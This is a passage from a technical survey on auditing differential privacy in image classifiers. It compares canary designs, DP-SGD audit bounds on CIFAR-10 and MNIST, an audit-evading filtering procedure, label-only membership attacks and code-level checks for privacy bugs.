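On the same non-private CIFAR-10 models, the audit found 31% of members with IBIS canaries and 15% with metagradient canaries, which did worse than mislabelling alone. On MNIST, the rates were 29% and 6%. IBIS took only 1.2 hours on CIFAR-10 because it keeps updating one model, whereas the metagradient method retrains from scratch after each change.

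These models had no privacy protection, so the percentages cannot be converted into bounds for DP-SGD. Dagréou and colleagues separately audited DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, using a version of IBIS that accounts for gradient clipping and the one-run analysis by Mahloujifar and co-workers. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the empirical ε over 15 runs.

| Theoretical ε | IBIS | Metagradient | Mislabelled | Ordinary |
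|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 ± 0.38 | 0.86 ± 0.30 | 0.45 ± 0.43 | 0.21 ± 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.21 ± 0.21 | 0.38 ± 0.32 | 0.16 ± 0.16 | 0.25 ± 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.18 ± 0.26 | 0.32 ± 0.31 | 0.11 ± 0.10 | 0.15 ± 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.13 ± 0.17 | 0.12 ± 0.13 | 0.09 ± 0.11 | 0.08 ± 0.14 |

IBIS and metagradient canaries did about equally well. At ε = 10, both clearly beat the simpler kinds, with bounds near a tenth of the theoretical value. At ε = 4 and below, all four kinds differed by less than the spread between runs. This may be because the noise in DP-SGD already obscures each canary's effect on its own loss, so removing the smaller effects of other canaries helps little.

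Designed canaries are still harder to detect in one-run audits than in multi-run audits, even when models are trained without privacy. Dagréou and colleagues also tested a single canary from OptiFluence, a related method for multi-run audits, on 1,288 non-private models. The true positive rate was 72%, compared with 31% for IBIS. The OptiFluence audit took about 170 GPU hours, including canary design, while IBIS and its one-run audit took 1.3. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since the first is measured across many models for one canary and the second across many canaries in one model.

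### Measuring the loss on a different image

All of these methods score a canary by its own loss. Yoon and colleagues instead let the auditor measure the loss on a different image from the one used in training. Training on a canary changes the weights in ways that may show up more clearly on some other input. The post-processing property of differential privacy allows this, provided that the choice of input does not depend on which models trained on the canary.

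Their multi-run audits used 128 models trained with a canary, usually a blank image, and 128 trained without it. They then changed the canary's pixels to separate the two groups' losses. Their first objective pushed the average losses apart, but it kept adjusting the canary for models that were already easy to tell apart. The second, adaptive objective stopped adjusting for a model once its loss was 0.2 below the average loss of the models trained without the canary.

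Computing the changes requires the weights of the final models. For a black-box version, the auditor trains a surrogate for each model to imitate its outputs, and crafts the image on the surrogates. The bounds at a theoretical ε of 10 were:

| Image on which the auditor measures the loss | MNIST, weights available | MNIST, outputs only | CIFAR-10, weights available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planted canary | 4.11 | 4.11 | 0.30 |
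| Crafted, first objective | 5.61 | 4.40 | 1.05 |
| Crafted, adaptive objective | 6.68 | 4.51 | 4.10 |

In the black-box case, the gain was about 10%, from 4.11 to 4.51. The baseline, a blank image, gave 1.29 on MNIST at the same ε in the comparison of four canary types, and the main text does not explain the difference.

The procedure, as Yoon and colleagues describe it, also has a validity problem because it crafts the image on the same models it then uses to measure the error rates. An MNIST image has 784 adjustable pixels and there are only 256 models to separate, so the optimisation could find an image that happens to separate these particular models even if the canary had left no trace. The black-box version has the same weakness because its surrogates imitate the audited models.

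One of their results suggests that this problem occurs in practice. When they combined crafted images with the worst-case starting weights of Annamalai and De Cristofaro, the average bounds were 9.90 on MNIST and 9.93 on CIFAR-10, almost the theoretical 10. At that ε, with full batches, the members' and non-members' scores can be at most two standard deviations apart. With 128 models per group and a fixed threshold midway between them, the best possible attack would typically certify an ε of about 6.9. Choosing the best threshold afterwards raises this somewhat, but in simulations by Dorseuil and colleagues, this rarely pushed a bound above the true value when the groups were this small. An average of 9.9 over ten audits is therefore too high for valid lower bounds at this sample size.

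An auditor could remove the doubt by crafting the image on one set of models and measuring the loss on another, though this would take more training runs. Without that check, the black-box figure of 4.51 is weak evidence that a different input reveals more than the canary does. The method also does not help a one-run auditor, who has no second group of models to learn the right input from.

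## What does a low loss-based estimate tell an auditor?

One-run audits that rank canaries by loss usually return an empirical ε below 1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained at a theoretical ε of 8 or 10. The final model may leak very little about its training images, or it may leak more in a way that doesn't change the loss on the canaries. The canaries may also leak less than other images would have.

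An audit can't distinguish these explanations because the empirical ε is only a lower bound. An estimate of 0.2 is compatible with a true ε of 0.2, 2 or 10. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr give an extreme example of how an audit can miss a leak because its canaries are unrepresentative. Their version of the Name and Shame procedure reveals only whether one particular photograph was in the training set, so an auditor who plants other canaries finds no leak. Even an attack on 50,000 images that included the photograph would have a true positive rate at most 0.002 percentage points above its false positive rate.

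The auditor can repeat the audit with another score or other canaries, and a clearly higher bound would show that the first audit missed some of the leakage. If the bound stays low, that is some evidence that the model leaks little, but only a proof of a smaller upper bound would confirm this.

### A training procedure that defeats image canaries

Modi and colleagues designed a version of DP-SGD to lower audit results. Once per epoch, the trainer removes the most unusual images in each class from the training set. By default, an image counts as unusual if its gradient has a very large entry. The trainer can instead use the margin by which the model prefers another class to the image's label. It removes five images per class in each of 100 epochs, which amounts to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set and 8.3% of the MNIST training set.

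Dropping the highest-scoring images does not weaken the theoretical guarantee, because each image's score depends only on that image and the privately trained model. Suppose the trainer drops the two highest-scoring images from a class with scores of 9, 7 and 4, leaving the 4. If the class also contains a canary with a score of 8, the trainer drops the 9 and the 8, leaving the 7 and the 4. The remaining datasets with and without the canary still differ by exactly one image, so the usual accounting for the next noisy step still applies. The proof also requires that training doesn't depend on the order of the images.

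In this example the canary still affects training after its removal, because it saved the image with a score of 7. An auditor who measures only the canary's own loss may miss this effect.

Modi and colleagues repeated their multi-run audits with the filter, again at a theoretical ε of 10.

| Canary | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
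| Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image with adversarial pixel changes | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| ClipBKD image | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

Test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in all of these audits. In a wider set of 25 combinations of dataset, network and ε, it fell by at most 1.5 points in 24. The exception was a model trained on shopping records at ε = 10, whose accuracy dropped from 87.7% to 83.1%.

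The smaller differences in the table are unreliable. For a blank canary on CIFAR-10, what appears to be the same filtered audit gave estimates of 0, 0.36 and 0.43 in three experiments, while the unfiltered audit gave 0.46. Filtering only every ten epochs gave 1.39. When Modi and colleagues chose the threshold on separate models, as a valid audit requires, the estimate for this canary at ε = 10 was zero with or without the filter. The large drops for ClipBKD images are harder to attribute to chance.

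They also ran a one-run audit with 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 canaries, scored by the final model's loss. They tried every combination of "in" and "out" guess counts and kept the highest bound, which was 0.20 without the filter and 0.10 with it. The filter had removed about 75% of the canaries, so the loss audit gave nearly the same answer whether the canaries stayed in for the whole run or the filter removed most of them. Both bounds are also low enough that the search over guess counts alone could have produced them.

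### What happens to the other images?

The filter removes the kind of image that auditors plant as canaries but keeps about 90% of the training images. An auditor may therefore learn little about the remaining images from a low estimate for the canaries. Earlier research found a "privacy onion" effect, in which removing the most exposed examples makes some of the remaining ones more exposed.

To check for this effect, Modi and colleagues trained 1,000 models on MNIST, half of them with a blank canary, and measured the loss on every ordinary training image. The best of these images gave a much weaker audit than the canary had given without the filter, and its estimate was zero when the threshold was chosen separately. As they describe the experiment, however, the two groups differed only in the canary, so every model was trained on all the ordinary images. The experiment therefore shows that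 other images' losses do not reveal whether the canary was included, but it can't measure how much an ordinary image's loss reveals about that image's own membership.

Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of canary can matter. It used a version of MNIST in which 75% of the digits in each class have one colour and 25% another. Without the filter, a canary in the rarer colour gave an estimate of 1.145, and one in the common colour gave 0.043. An auditor who planted only typical images would have missed most of the leak. The filter removed about 3–4% of the rarer images and 1% of the common ones. When the rarer colour made up only 0.5% of each class, the filter removed all of those images.

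### Canaries built against the filter

Modi and colleagues tried to optimise a canary image that would pass the filter and still be detectable. They penalised its gradient for exceeding the filter's cut-off and simulated training after each change to the pixels. The filter then removed the image after 13 to 17 epochs on average, instead of about 6, but the image never lasted to the end of training. It also gave lower estimates than the original image, 1.96 compared with 2.45 without the filter and 0 compared with 0.65 with it.

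This was only one attempt, and its objective was crude. To avoid differentiating through all of training, it minimised the image's loss on the initial model as a stand-in for how detectable the image would be at the end of training.

Auditors who could set gradients directly did better. In one attack, they planted 500 copies of a gradient just small enough to stay below the filter's cut-off throughout training. The estimated ε was 27.26 with or without the filter. This figure measures the combined leakage from all 500 canaries, so it does not contradict a theoretical ε of 10 for one example.

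A second attack exploited the filter by planting 500 gradients of size 1 and 600 of size 5/6 in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled out. On MNIST the estimate was 4.43 without the filter, but it rose to 27.26 when the filter's settings made it remove only the larger gradients, leaving the smaller ones uncancelled. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce this with images, because they couldn't control the size of an image's gradient from one epoch to the next.

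They conclude that either the filtered procedure has a smaller true ε than the theory predicts or auditors need better tests. The gradient attacks make weak tests the more likely explanation for an auditor who can insert gradients, because a group of gradients that avoids the filter leaks as much as before. When the auditor plants a single image and sees the published final model, the evidence doesn't favour either explanation. Modi and colleagues say that their empirical ε measures resistance to current attacks and is not a formal guarantee.

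### When the outputs hide membership

The loss score can also miss a leak when a defence changes the classifier's outputs. HAMP, a defence against membership attacks, replaces the model's confidences with values taken from its outputs on random noise images, rearranged so that the classes keep their original order. Suppose a canary's label gets a probability of 0.97 from a model trained on it and 0.55 from a model that was not. The losses are 0.03 and 0.60, which an auditor could tell apart. After HAMP, both probabilities come from the same pool of noise outputs, so the losses no longer differ systematically, even though the weights still contain whatever the model memorised.

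HAMP also flattens confidences during training by using softer labels and rewarding uncertain predictions. Another defence, RelaxLoss, keeps the training loss above a target by taking a step that raises the loss whenever a batch's loss falls below it. Either method can make members' losses more like those of non-members.

Aerni and colleagues attacked HAMP using only its predicted labels. They queried the model on 18 shifted and flipped copies of each image and recorded whether it classified each copy correctly. Then they trained a logistic regression on the same 18 results from reference models and used it to predict membership. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, LiRA found 2.1% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, and the label-only attack found almost three times as many. Mislabelled canaries are especially vulnerable to this attack, because memorising one changes the predicted label itself.

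Modi and colleagues later reproduced the label-only attack with 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 models. It found 28.5% of members under HAMP and 0.95% under their filter, again at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They attribute the difference to the filter removing the canaries before the model memorises them, whereas HAMP only hides the confidences. They ran this test without DP-SGD's noise, so it is weak evidence about private training. It also used the kind of canary that the filter is good at removing. Even so, 0.95% is more than nine times the 0.1% that random guessing would find.

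Aerni and colleagues found similar problems in other defences:

- **Distillation through synthetic images.** The trainer uses a model trained on private data to teach a second model that sees only synthetic pictures. This defence looked like one of the most private on ordinary images, but an attack on mislabelled canaries found 72.2% of members.
- **Self-supervised training.** The trainer first teaches a network to represent images without using their labels, then adds a simple classifier. The final models assigned the wrong labels to only 1.3% of the mislabelled canaries they had trained on, so these canaries were a poor test. An attack on the internal representations of unfamiliar images found up to 65% of members.

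Changing only the loss or only the canaries would have been less effective against the self-supervised models. Aerni and colleagues argue that an auditor should adapt both to the training method. A developer auditing their own model can avoid the problem with HAMP more simply by computing the loss before the masking step.

In the same tests, a DP-SGD model with 91% accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times less than these heuristic defences at similar accuracy, even though it was trained with almost no noise and its theoretical ε was above 10⁸. Aerni and colleagues tried three kinds of canary and attacked the final model with LiRA, and they knew of no better attack on a final DP-SGD model. Such a model may be much more private than its guarantee suggests, or the attack may be weak.

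### Better scores for the same model

Later work provides more evidence that the loss misses part of the leak. In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr correct for a canary's difficulty without training reference models. They query the audited model on similar images that were not in its training set, either from the test set or from an image generator that produces variations of the canary. The model's scores on these images replace the scores that offline LiRA would take from reference models.

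Tests of this method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a related image dataset, used mislabelled canaries. For models trained with DP-SGD, it gave a higher empirical ε than the loss-based audit by Steinke and colleagues. It also helped in audits of undefended models and models defended with RelaxLoss. The similar images must not be too close to the canary, because a model that has memorised the canary may also give those images unusually high scores.

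For the generated images, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr reported the best result from up to 36 combinations of generator settings, which favours their method. Another variant computes the neighbours' scores on an early checkpoint, so it isn't a black-box audit.

Different attacks also find different members. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) reports large disparities between attacks and variation caused by randomness, and recommends combining attacks. *XposedMIA* (2026) describes newer label-only attacks that need fewer queries, and attacks that use the explanations some services return with their predictions. A low loss-based estimate may therefore not apply to a service that reveals more than class probabilities.

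Jebreel and colleagues take the opposite view and argue that membership attacks overstate practical risk. They require an attack to be at least 95% precise when only one candidate in ten is a member. At that membership rate, the label-only results above correspond to a precision of 97% for HAMP and 51% for the filter, and those results used deliberately vulnerable canaries. A low estimate on realistic images may reassure a developer worried about outside attackers, but it is much less useful for checking a guarantee that covers every possible example.

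### What a loose audit can still detect

A loose audit can still expose a fault if its lower bound exceeds the claimed ε at the stated confidence level. Tramèr and colleagues found the faulty MNIST training code this way, with a lower bound of 2.79 against a claimed ε of 0.21. They estimate that a much smaller audit, taking about eight GPU hours, would have been enough to reject the claim. They also knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes.

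That fault was unusually easy to detect because the claimed ε was tiny and the code left out almost all of the noise. The bounds reported for CIFAR-10 give a rough idea of what other audits would miss. If a developer had claimed an ε lower than the code's actual ε, each audit below would have exposed the false claim only if the claimed ε was smaller than that audit's bound.

| Audit | Source | Theoretical ε of the run | Bound |
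|---|---|---|---|
| One run, loss, mislabelled images | Modi and colleagues | 10 | 0.20 |
| One run, loss, IBIS images | Dagréou and colleagues | 10 | 0.98 |
| One run, loss, Gradient Max images | Boglioni and colleagues | 8 | 0.97 |
| Same, pretrained model | Boglioni and colleagues | 8 | 1.79 |
| 200 models, loss, worst-case starting weights | Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 10 | 4.96 |
| One run, planted gradients, every step visible | *Let's Ask Gauss* | 8 | 6.65 |

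A one-run loss audit of a model trained from random weights could therefore miss an error that raised ε from 1 to 8 or even 10. For the simple Gaussian mechanism, ε rises from 0.92 to 9.99 when the noise falls to an eighth of its intended level. The relationship differs for DP-SGD with random batches, but the Gaussian example suggests that code could leave out most of the noise and still pass the audit. Several of these bounds are also the highest found across many guess counts, so a valid audit would miss somewhat larger errors.

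With a claim of ε = 8, the audit would be even less sensitive. In the third row of the table, the bound is about 12% of the theoretical ε. If that ratio held, an error would have to raise ε to about 66 before the bound passed 8. The number of guesses also limits the audit. A one-run audit with 500 canaries can certify at most ε = 5.1, so it could not reject a claim of 8 even if the code added no noise.

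White-box audits can detect smaller errors. *Let's Ask Gauss* tested three deliberate mistakes in DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, each with a claimed ε of 8. All the auditors saw every training step and used 5,000 planted gradients.

| Error | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | *Let's Ask Gauss* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the clipping threshold | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
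| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the stated sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

The new auditor exposed all three errors, the analysis by Mahloujifar and colleagues exposed two, and the analysis by Steinke and colleagues exposed none. With 5,000 canaries, the Steinke analysis could not have certified more than about 7.4 even with perfect guesses, so it could not have rejected a claim of 8.

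Because the new auditor fits normal distributions to the canaries' scores, its confidence level depends on those scores being close to normal. The three errors changed the means and spreads but left the scores close to normal, which a different bug might not do. The comparison did not include a loss-based audit, but the bounds for final models suggest that such an audit would have missed all three errors.

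A developer with access to the code can test it directly instead of relying on membership guesses. Cebere and colleagues run the program on two datasets that differ by one example, recording the outputs of the noisy steps in the first run and replaying them in the second. They then check whether the inputs to each noisy step differ by more than the limit the code declares. This can reveal a miscalculated limit even when the final model's loss does not. Tramèr and colleagues use a simpler check. If a batch of B examples has a gradient longer than B times the declared limit for one example, that limit must be wrong.
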